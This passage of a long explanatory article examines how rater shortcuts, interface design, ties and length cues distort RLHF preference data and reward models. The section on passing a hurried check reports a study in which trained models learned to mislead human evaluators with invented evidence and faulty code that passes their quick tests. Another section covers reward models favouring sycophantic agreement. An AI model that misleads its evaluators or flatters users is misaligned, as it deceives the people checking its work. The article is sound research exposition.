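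Correcting for position is easier to justify. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and added a term for position to the same formula. As long as the site assigns sides at random, an answer's side is unrelated to its quality, so removing the effect of position doesn't remove the effect of quality.

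Random assignment would also help measure the effect of formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side, and running experiments that vary the formatting but not the content. For example, a site could show some voters an answer with bold text and others the same answer without it. With enough votes, a difference between the two groups would show the effect of the bold text.

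## What shortcuts do to preference data and trained models

How much harm shortcuts do to a reward model depends mainly on whether they scatter errors at random or push them in one direction.

### Mixing careful and unread rankings

Suppose a share $s$ of rankings don't depend on the answers' content, for example because the raters left the list as it was. We can call these unread rankings, although some of the raters may have read the answers and had no preference. In the other rankings, raters put answer A above answer B with probability $p$.

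If the software shuffles every list, an unread ranking puts A above B half the time. The share of all rankings that favour A is then

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = (1-s)\,p + \frac{s}{2}.$$

Nobody seems to have measured $s$ for lists of AI outputs, so this example uses 31.6%, the estimate from an anchor question in the US survey about identity. If careful raters prefer A 80% of the time, the rate in the data is 70.5%, and the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.87.

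A still wins, because any preference above 50% stays above 50%. But collecting more rankings of the same kind makes the 70.5% estimate more precise without moving it closer to 80%. Small leads also become harder to detect, so a developer needs about 2.1 times as many comparisons.

The gaps don't all shrink in proportion:

| Careful raters prefer A | Data show | Score gap from careful rankings | Score gap from the data |
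|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.8% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 70.5% | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 83.5% | 4.60 | 1.62 |

Dilution weakens the clearest preferences most. An error that makes 99% of careful raters reject an answer should carry more than three times the penalty of a fault that 80% object to. In the diluted data, it carries less than twice the penalty.

Suppose a developer compares two systems and always lists the first one on top, and raters leave that order unchanged when they don't read the outputs. Every unread ranking then favours the first system, and its recorded share is $(1-s)p + s$. With $s$ at 31.6%, if careful raters prefer the first system only 40% of the time, its recorded share is 59%, so the worse system wins. At the same $s$, the first system wins whenever careful raters prefer it more than 27% of the time.

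Shuffling therefore turns a bias into dilution, which can still change the winner if raters skip some prompts more than others. Suppose half of the prompts are short and half are long and technical. Careful raters prefer system A to system B 35% of the time on the short prompts and 70% on the long ones, so A wins 52.5% overall. If raters read all the short lists but submit half of the long ones unread, A's share on the long prompts falls to 60% and its overall share to 47.5%. B now wins, although the software shuffled every list. Such uneven noise is likely in practice, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

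### One unread ranking, 36 pairs

When a rater ranks nine answers without reading them, 36 unread pairs enter the data. If 36 different raters had each compared one pair, about 11 pairs would be unread and the other 25 would still give information about the answers. When one rater ranks the whole list, there is a 68.4% chance that all 36 pairs come from careful reading and a 31.6% chance that none do. The average number of unread pairs is the same, but if the single rater doesn't read the answers, the data for that prompt contain nothing that could correct the error.

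The wrong pairs also cluster. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer is in eight pairs, so one badly misplaced answer can make several pairs wrong at once. An arbitrary order gets 18 of the 36 pairs right on average, as 36 coin tosses would, but the number of correct pairs has a standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 3 for coin tosses. If the displayed order is the exact reverse of the right one, all 36 pairs are wrong.

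Weighting also affects how much unread rankings contribute to training, because raters probably skip long lists most often. Suppose half of the lists have four answers and 10% of those are unread, while the other half have nine answers and 40% are unread. If each prompt has the same weight, as in OpenAI's loss formula, 25% of the training signal comes from unread rankings. If each pair has the same weight, the share is 36%, because longer lists produce more pairs.

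### Errors that more raters can and cannot cancel

Extra raters help if their errors are independent. In the shuffled example, one ranking favours A 70.5% of the time. If the software shuffles the list separately for each rater, a majority of three raters favours A 79% of the time, and a majority of nine 91%.

In the fixed-order example, adding raters makes the wrong result more likely. A single rater ranks the worse system higher 59% of the time, but a majority of nine raters does so 71% of the time. The same thing can happen with a surface cue such as length, even if the software shuffles the list, because shuffling doesn't change which answer is longer.

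Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, do similar arithmetic for a hypothetical case in which distressing work changes what raters prefer. If a fraction $f$ of judgments shifts by $\delta$, the average shifts by $f\delta$, regardless of the number of raters. For example, if 20% of judgments shift 15 percentage points towards one type of answer, the average shifts 3 percentage points.

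Similarity between raters does a second kind of harm, because it reduces the amount of independent information. For $N$ raters in groups of $n$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between judgments in the same group, the effective number of raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate AI outputs. But raters who share an employer, instructions and a screen could plausibly share shortcuts too.

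### What dilution does to trained models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested dilution directly by training reward models on an Anthropic dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to 50% of the pairs. Half of the pairs from unread, shuffled rankings are correct by chance, so swapping 10% of the labels has the same average effect as leaving 20% of the rankings unread, and swapping 50% makes the labels random.

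Wu measured the margin, the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for a model with 2 billion parameters. These figures correspond to about 33% and 65% unread rankings, so the smaller model would lose half its margin at roughly the rate found in the identity survey.

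A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of labels swapped. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, and dilution shrinks most score gaps long before it reverses them.

Reward models trained on noisier labels also gave scores that correlated more strongly with length. The correlation was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with pure noise, although the paper appears to use a different correlation measure for each. Random errors can therefore make a reward model rely on a surface cue even if the raters never used it.

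Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and judged the picks with the model trained on clean labels. More swapping led to smaller gains, and at 50% the picks were no better than random. But the scores each reward model gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. That would be expected even if the scores were unrelated to quality, since the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 8.

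The harm also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is worrying because raters have the most reason to guess on close pairs. But the experiment probably overstates the harm, because it reversed every selected pair, and a rater who guesses would get half of them right.

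Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong preference labels affect the language models trained on them in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as an assistant, using a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used a larger reward model to define which answers were really better. While fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, a rise of 10 percentage points in wrong labels lowered the trained model's win rate against the original by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same rise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

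If 31.6% of rankings are made without reading the outputs, that alone makes about 16% of labels wrong, a range where the losses were mild. But raters also make mistakes when they read carefully. If careful raters pick the better answer 84% of the time, the unread rankings raise the total error from 16% to 27%, close to where the losses start to grow faster.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports a gradual decline. On RewardBench, a test that uses pairs of answers where the better one is known, a reward model scored 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 72.2% when three quarters were. When all the labels were random, it scored 53.2%, about the same as guessing. More data can partly make up for independent noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the predicted learning trend still appeared when 33.6% of 300,000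 labels were wrong, though in theory it needs more comparisons to appear.

Estimates of noise in real datasets don't show how many raters took shortcuts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the share of noisy labels at 3.6% in HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset, and 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. If the only cause were raters ranking responses without reading them, 39% would mean they did so in 78% of the comparisons. Honest disagreement and difficult prompts probably account for much of that noise.

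### Why screen position is different from length

Most reward models score one answer at a time, with no record of where it appeared on the rater's screen. If the software shuffled the lists, position is unrelated to anything in the text, so the reward model can't learn the raters' position habits, which only add noise. But length, headings and confident wording are part of the text, so if raters favour them, the reward model can learn to score them higher.

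A fixed order removes this protection. If one system's answers are always at the top, raters who favour the top also favour that system's style. A reward model could then learn to score that style highly, even with no information about where answers appeared on the screen.

Some reward models that read two answers together are sensitive to the order of the answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order moved one such model's score on a test of instruction following from 75.8 to 29.6. Position within a single answer can also matter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an option's position in a list within the text affected every reward model tested, with deviations of 2% to 28%. Neither result shows that the models learned this sensitivity from raters.

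No published study appears to have traced how people's default-order rankings affect a trained model. Wu's random swaps match the average effect of unread, shuffled lists, but Wu swapped pairs one by one, so the experiment doesn't capture the clusters of errors that a single ranking produces. A related paper on AI judges, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), found that a cosmetic change in the order of what the judges read changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, but it left the effect on model training for later work. A direct test would collect rankings of the same answers with fixed and shuffled starting orders, then train a reward model on each set.

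### Reward models that favour length and other cues

The evidence for surface cues is much stronger. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three preference datasets, of which only WebGPT has labels from human raters:

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Preferred answer is the longer one | Correlation between length and reward | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
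|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

In WebGPT's comparison data, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often, 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Raters would produce that 55.7% if they picked the longer answer regardless of content in about 11% of comparisons and had no preference about length in the rest. The longer answers may also have been better.

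The last column comes from the next stage, in which the researchers trained a language model to get higher scores. Its WebGPT answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average. The researchers compared the rewards of old and new answers of similar length to see how much of the gain in reward remained. Few old and new WebGPT answers were similar in length, so the 2% is uncertain. The share was 15% in a version that drifted less from the original model.

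Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the model trained this way beat the original in 56% of comparisons, while the model trained with the real reward model did so in 58%. AI judges decided these comparisons and may have favoured length too. However, the length-only model's answers averaged just 118 tokens, so length alone can't explain the whole result.

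Balancing the data by length did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation with length disappeared in WebGPT, but accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The researchers also found that the reward models learned little from most training pairs, and that in the pairs the models predicted most confidently, the longer answer tended to be the preferred one. A reward model may therefore learn an easy cue from a small part of the data.

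These experiments can't fully separate length from quality. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

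The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People mostly agreed with the models about lists, so choosing them wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

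Some of this comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets, so the source of these preferences is uncertain. The people in the experiment had to explain each choice in writing, so they may have read more carefully than the raters who labelled the training data. That would widen the gap between them and the models.

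Further training on examples in which the exaggerated version lost reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, but the training overcorrected for lists and for agreement with the user, so disagreement rose for both.

### How optimisation amplifies a cue

A reward model with a mild preference for length can produce a language model with an extreme one. Developers usually train the language model to increase its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. For an ideal training process, the result is

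$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi^*$ is the same probability after training, $r$ is the reward, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If one answer's reward is $\Delta r$ higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$.

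Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a short answer and a longer one of the same quality. Careful raters choose each equally often, but 31.6% of all rankings favour the longer answer regardless of content. The longer answer is therefore preferred in 65.8% of rankings, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.65. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained model writes the longer answer 65.8% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ this rises to 79%, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ to 96%.

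In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, under light optimisation, a trait becomes more common if the original model's answers with the trait score higher on average than those without it. As optimisation gets stronger, the highest scores matter more, so a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can make a trait more common even if it scores poorly on average. Optimisation has little to amplify if the original model almost never shows the trait.

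They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so optimisation can also strengthen a preference for accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that raters' shortcuts caused the higher scores for agreement.

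### Training models to pass a hurried check

A language model could also learn to write errors that hurried raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so a person reading 240 words a minute could read only about a fifth of one in that time. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

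The researchers trained the models with three different rewards. For the reading task, one reward model came from Chatbot Arena votes and another from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they noticed in a pilot that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. The table shows what happened after training:

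| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, but their quick checks had become less useful. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but more often passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved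 and the models misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues present this as an unintended result of ordinary training, but other researchers who later examined the code disputed that. During training on the reading task, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, so the language model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models did not get the story, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. In the programming task, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

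The critics reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer language model and the full story for both models. This time, accuracy rose along with reward. When they put the missing-text problems back, accuracy was much lower but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall during training. Missing text therefore mattered a great deal, but the change of model or prompting probably mattered too. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain models with the other two rewards.

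In a published reply, the original researchers said that truncation is common in training software. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. That makes the experiment a reasonable model of raters who judge an argument without reading the source, and the human results show how badly such raters can judge. But the paper did not mention these restrictions, and the rerun suggests that the effect may be much weaker when the reward model can check an answer against the text. The effect sizes in the table are therefore poor estimates of the effect in ordinary training.

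## How the interface changes the ranking

The design of a rating screen makes some shortcuts easy and others impossible. But most experiments on screen design measured time, agreement or how often raters used each option, not how many took shortcuts, so the link between design and shortcuts is often an inference.

### Six interfaces compared

Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested six interfaces in one experiment in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, posted in October 2026). A program showed people summaries of a news article or edited versions of a photograph, collected their opinions, and used them to choose settings for the next versions. The aim was to suit one person's taste, so the task differs from rating answers for a training dataset.

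| Interface | What the participant does | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | Rates one version on a slider | Not possible |
| Pair | Chooses between two versions | Possible |
| Several scores | Rates each version in a list on its own slider | Possible |
| Strict ranking | Puts a list in order | Not possible |
| Ranking with ties | Puts a list in order | Possible |
| Ranking with distance | Places each version in a labelled box on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent", leaving gaps where needed | Possible |

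Every interface also had an "I don't know" option. The researchers recruited 635 people through the online platform Prolific and kept 360, or 30 for each combination of interface and task. Participants had to have a good record on Prolific, take part only once and give consistent personal details. The researchers also dropped people who spent 3 seconds or less on a round of summaries, or 1 second or less on a round of photos. These time cutoffs removed some of the people most likely to take shortcuts, so they may have hidden any difference in how much the interfaces encouraged rushing.

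Each participant worked on three articles or three photos, for up to 20 rounds each. The program began using their feedback in the fifth round, and from then on they could stop when they were satisfied.

The researchers expected pairs to work better than single scores, and the data supported this. People who compared pairs spent less time on each item and needed fewer rounds. Two other sets of hypotheses were not supported. Lists did not clearly improve the results over single scores or pairs. Within lists, ranking did no better than sliders, and allowing ties did no better than forcing a strict order.

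Lists took longer per screen than pairs. If the paper's times are in seconds, its fitted models imply about 40 seconds for a pair of summaries and just under 70 for a ranking with distance, which seems to have contained four summaries. Both work out to 18 or 19 seconds per summary. For photos, the models imply about 7 seconds for a pair and 22 for a list, or 3.4 and 5.5 seconds per photo. Ou and colleagues conclude that lists don't take more time per item, but these figures support that conclusion only for text.

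Ranking a list of four summaries produces six pairwise comparisons in less than 70 seconds, while judging the same six pairs separately would take four minutes. Raters save some of this time legitimately, by reading each summary only once, but they may save some by guessing, and the times don't show how much.

The researchers' last hypotheses were that ranking with distance would beat pairs and the other lists. They recommend this format, mainly because they found that both people's ratings of its results and the program's estimate of how much people liked them were higher. The photo results support this. For text, people gave higher ratings than with a single slider, but the advantage over several sliders could be due to chance. The paper's table shows that the program's estimate for text was higher for pairs than for ranking with distance, with no clear difference between ranking with distance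 and the other two rankings, although the researchers write that ranking with distance did best.

The estimate is also a weak measure of quality, because the program calculated it from the same feedback the estimate was supposed to evaluate. The researchers also used different optimisation methods for some interfaces. ROUGE and BLEU, two scores that compare a summary's wording with a human-written one, stayed flat over the rounds, though the summaries became slightly shorter. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between ranking with distance and pairs. The evidence for ranking with distance therefore comes mostly from the photos, and the researchers prefer pairs when speed matters most.

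Ranking with distance could still suit long lists of AI outputs, because a rater can put the middle answers in the same box instead of guessing their order.

### Ties and "don't know"

The strict ranking and the ranking with ties differed only in whether people could give two items the same place. With text, people who had to give a strict order used "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could give ties. They seem to have used it to avoid choosing, so a high count of "don't know" answers may partly reflect a missing tie option. With photos, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

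People recorded about seven ties per article when ranking with distance, about three in the ordinary ranking with ties, and about two when comparing pairs. But the researchers counted tied pairs, and a list of four items has six pairs, while a two-item screen has one. The higher counts for lists therefore don't show that people were more willing to call two items equal.

Raters often use a tie option when they have one. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. When they did choose, they agreed with an AI judge's correctness scores in 41 of 57 cases. Ties on Chatbot Arena are most common between closely matched models, as expected if voters use them honestly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% for pairs of models with many votes, and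 21.1% for closely matched pairs. *TODO* (2024) found that 29.4% of all votes in a published Arena dataset were ties, but this is not a median across pairs of models.

Annotation guidelines typically rule out ties, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), for example, raters compared two screen designs on a four-point scale without a neutral option.

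A forced choice changes what a reward model learns about the size of a preference. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, shows how. It sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + \nu\, p_B},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the strengths of the two answers and $\nu$ controls how often raters see no difference. At $\nu = 1$ there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* uses $\nu = 3$, which makes half of all comparisons between equal answers ties.

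Suppose A is twice as strong as B, a true score gap of 0.69. With $\nu = 3$, raters prefer A 40% of the time, prefer B 14% of the time and see no difference in the other 46%. If the interface forces a choice and raters break ties at random, A gets 63% of the choices, and an ordinary reward model learns a gap of 0.53, which is too small. If the developer lets raters declare ties and then drops them, as OpenAI did, A gets 74% of the remaining choices and the learned gap is 1.03, which is too large. Keeping the ties and fitting a model that includes them would avoid both errors.

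*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that reward models misjudge the strength of preferences when raters can't declare ties, and assumes that raters break ties at random. If they instead choose the upper or longer answer, forcing a choice can also bias the results toward such answers.

A tie button, like an "unsure" option, lets a rater skip the comparison. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, individual raters declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the group, which the paper interprets as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But a rater who compares carefully and declares a tie will also agree less with the group if most others pick a winner.

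Another option is to let raters mark a preference as slight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and had ten people repeat their judgments three days later. These raters preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The samples are small enough for that difference to be chance, but one would expect it if slight preferences are less stable.

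A tie and a "don't know" should have separate buttons. A tie means the rater compared the answers and found them about equal, which is useful information. "Don't know" means the rater couldn't judge, so the developer should leave that judgment out or ask someone with more expertise. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, reviewed every judgment marked "unsure" and dropped it after confirming the uncertainty.

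### Lists that start full

Many survey tools show a complete list and ask people to drag the items into order. *Drag-and-Drop Versus Numeric Entry Options* (Genter, García Trejo and Nichols, 2022) compared this format with typing a number beside each item. The US Census Bureau asked 1,293 of its temporary staff to rank six job tasks by how much time they spent on them. The survey software shuffled the tasks and assigned each person to one format at random.

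The two formats gave almost the same results. The tasks came out in the same order of average rank, and people took an average of 83 seconds with drag and drop and 86 seconds with typed numbers, after the researchers removed extreme times. The difference appeared in the lists that people left alone:

| What happened | Drag and drop | Typed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The order changed | 612 | 637 |
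| The order stayed the same and the software recorded it | 17 | 6 |
| The software recorded no answer | 17 | 4 |

Six items have 720 possible orders, so careful answers should match a shuffled list by chance about once in each group. The 17 matches with drag and drop, though only 2.6% of that group, therefore probably include people who did little or no ranking. These were mostly well-educated staff answering a question about their own jobs during working hours, so the rate could be much higher among raters who judge dozens of long AI answers a day.

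When Genter and colleagues tried the software themselves, it recorded nothing if they left the items alone, but saved the whole list if they moved one item slightly and put it back. A person who agreed with the displayed order and did nothing would therefore look the same in the data as someone who had skipped the question.

A ranking can include preferences the rater never formed, even if the rater changed the order. For example, a rater might see four AI answers in the order A, B, C, D, decide that D is best, drag it to the top and submit the list. The software records D, A, B, C and converts it into six preference pairs. The rater judged D against the other three, but the preferences for A over B, A over C and B over C come from the original display order. Nothing in the final ranking distinguishes these three pairs from real judgments, and a check for completely untouched lists would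 miss them.

Of the 647 people who typed numbers, 105 (16%) left an item blank, gave two items the same number or typed a number outside the range. Drag and drop produced cleaner data only because it could not record such answers. The researchers therefore recommend typed numbers in that software, although they would prefer a version that also moves the items into order as people type.

Another solution is to start with empty positions, as on InstructGPT's ranking screen, so that the developer can see which answers a rater hasn't placed. Requiring at least one move would be a weaker safeguard, because of the 18 people who answered suspiciously fast in the drag-and-drop group, 5 had changed the order.

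Smaller layout changes seem to matter less. *Testing different rank order question layouts for PC and smartphone respondests* describes an experiment in Spain in which people clicked on institutions in order of how much they trusted them. Showing the items in one column or two made no detectable difference, and moving the "next" button had little effect. The experiment found some evidence of lower data quality on smartphones. It used short items, so it doesn't show how well people can compare long answers on a small screen.

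### Scores and rankings of the same answers

A rater who scores answers one at a time can't copy the order on the screen, but can give everything a 5. Comparing two answers makes it harder to avoid deciding which is better. The two formats should still give similar results if they measure the same thing.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the interface changes the ranking of answers from Alpaca, an early open chatbot model. Workers on Mechanical Turk either scored each answer from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, with a tie option. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, these disagreed with the direct comparisons on about 59% of 500 pairs.

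Many people would read that as a reversal in most pairs, but most of the disagreements involved a tie:

| Results from scores and direct comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time. But the overall agreement of 40.6% is not much better than chance, since two unrelated sets of results with the same shares of ties and wins would agree on about 33% of pairs.

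The study also doesn't show that individual raters contradicted themselves, because 13 people gave the scores and another 13 made the comparisons. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between people. In a further test, raters scored two answers side by side on the same 1 to 7 scale. These scores still gave a different result from the separate scores in 58% of pairs. Since the scale was the same, either the side-by-side view or ordinary inconsistency could explain that disagreement.

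The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with another model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who collects comparisons and then tests with comparisons may overestimate the benefit.

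Other studies found closer agreement. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for one set of texts correlated at 0.85 with scores from people's pairwise comparisons. The texts were not AI outputs, and a correlation over a whole set can be high even if the two formats often give different orders for close pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 in pairwise comparison and 0.71 to 0.87 in single scoring. Some of these experts gave the highest or lowest score only 10% of the time and others 81%. This difference in how people use a scale doesn't arise when they choose between two items.

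None of these studies shows how often the same person's scores and rankings of the same AI outputs disagree. Researchers could measure this with a screen like InstructGPT's, where raters score answers and then rank them, but the two sets of judgments wouldn't be independent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) also combines the formats, having raters score each answer on requirements such as factual support and safety before comparing the answers side by side. Scoring first makes it harder to submit a preference without opening both answers, though a rater can still fill in the scores carelessly.

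### A rubric or an overall preference

A rubric breaks quality into criteria and gives points for each. In a large test with lawyers, a simple choice between two answers worked better than a rubric, even though a rubric makes raters look for specific things, which should block the shortcut of judging by overall impression.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 realistic legal tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate), produced by varying its instructions on depth, precision and similar qualities. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the same three answers in pairs. The 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

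In pairwise judgments, the lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, the higher-level answer scored better in 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. The researchers also combined the judgments for each task into an order of the three levels. The rank correlation between this order and the intended one averaged 0.908 for pairwise judgments and 0.150 for rubrics. The gap looks larger in the correlations partly because, with only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

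The rubrics did not separate the levels well. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, both answers got the same number of points. Another rubric might do better, and the researchers caution that theirs may not have matched the qualities they varied.

Pairwise judgments were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score. Whether they save time overall depends on the length of the list. Three answers need three judgments in either format, but nine answers need nine rubric scores or 36 comparisons. At these speeds, ranking nine answers would take about 43 minutes with rubrics and 69 with pairs. Choosing the pairs well would cut the comparisons to at most 19 and the time to about 36 minutes.

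Length may explain much of the result, because the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. The lawyers didn't always pick the longer answer, or they would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. But even a modest preference for length would have made pairwise judgment look more accurate.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker answer to make it longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs they had seen before, with the rewritten answer in place of the original. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

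The researchers estimated the role of length with a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

$L$ is the advantage associated with being longer, and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else. Solving the equations gives $L = 13.3$ percentage points and $Q = 7.0$. These add up to the original advantage of 20.3 points above chance, so about 66% of it is associated with length. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

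Yang and colleagues warn against reading the 66% as pure length bias. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers in other ways. The model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. In the original data, a larger difference in length did not make lawyers more likely to choose the higher-level answer, which suggests they were not simply rewarding extra words.

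Under the model, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time if neither answer had a length advantage. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments and length may have affected the rubric scores too. The lawyers' choices may therefore have been better mainly because length happened to match the intended quality. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may also explain part of the time saved. A rubric also shows why an answer lost, and it can change the final judgment, as in the earlier experiment where people filled in an error checklist before giving an overall score.

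### Making long answers easier to compare

When a screen shows only part of an answer, as OpenAssistant's did for long replies, raters can judge by the opening alone. A scrolling panel creates a similar temptation. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), raters compared two answers side by side and had to scroll to read the longer ones. The interface also hid the votes and author names from the original website, so raters could not simply follow other people's opinions. Showing the full text removes the extra click or scroll, but raters still have to read it.

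Some tools reorganise the text instead. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model to split each answer into short claims, each with one piece of information. The screen shows the two lists side by side, links similar claims and displays the less relevant ones in lighter grey. Raters can also open the original text.

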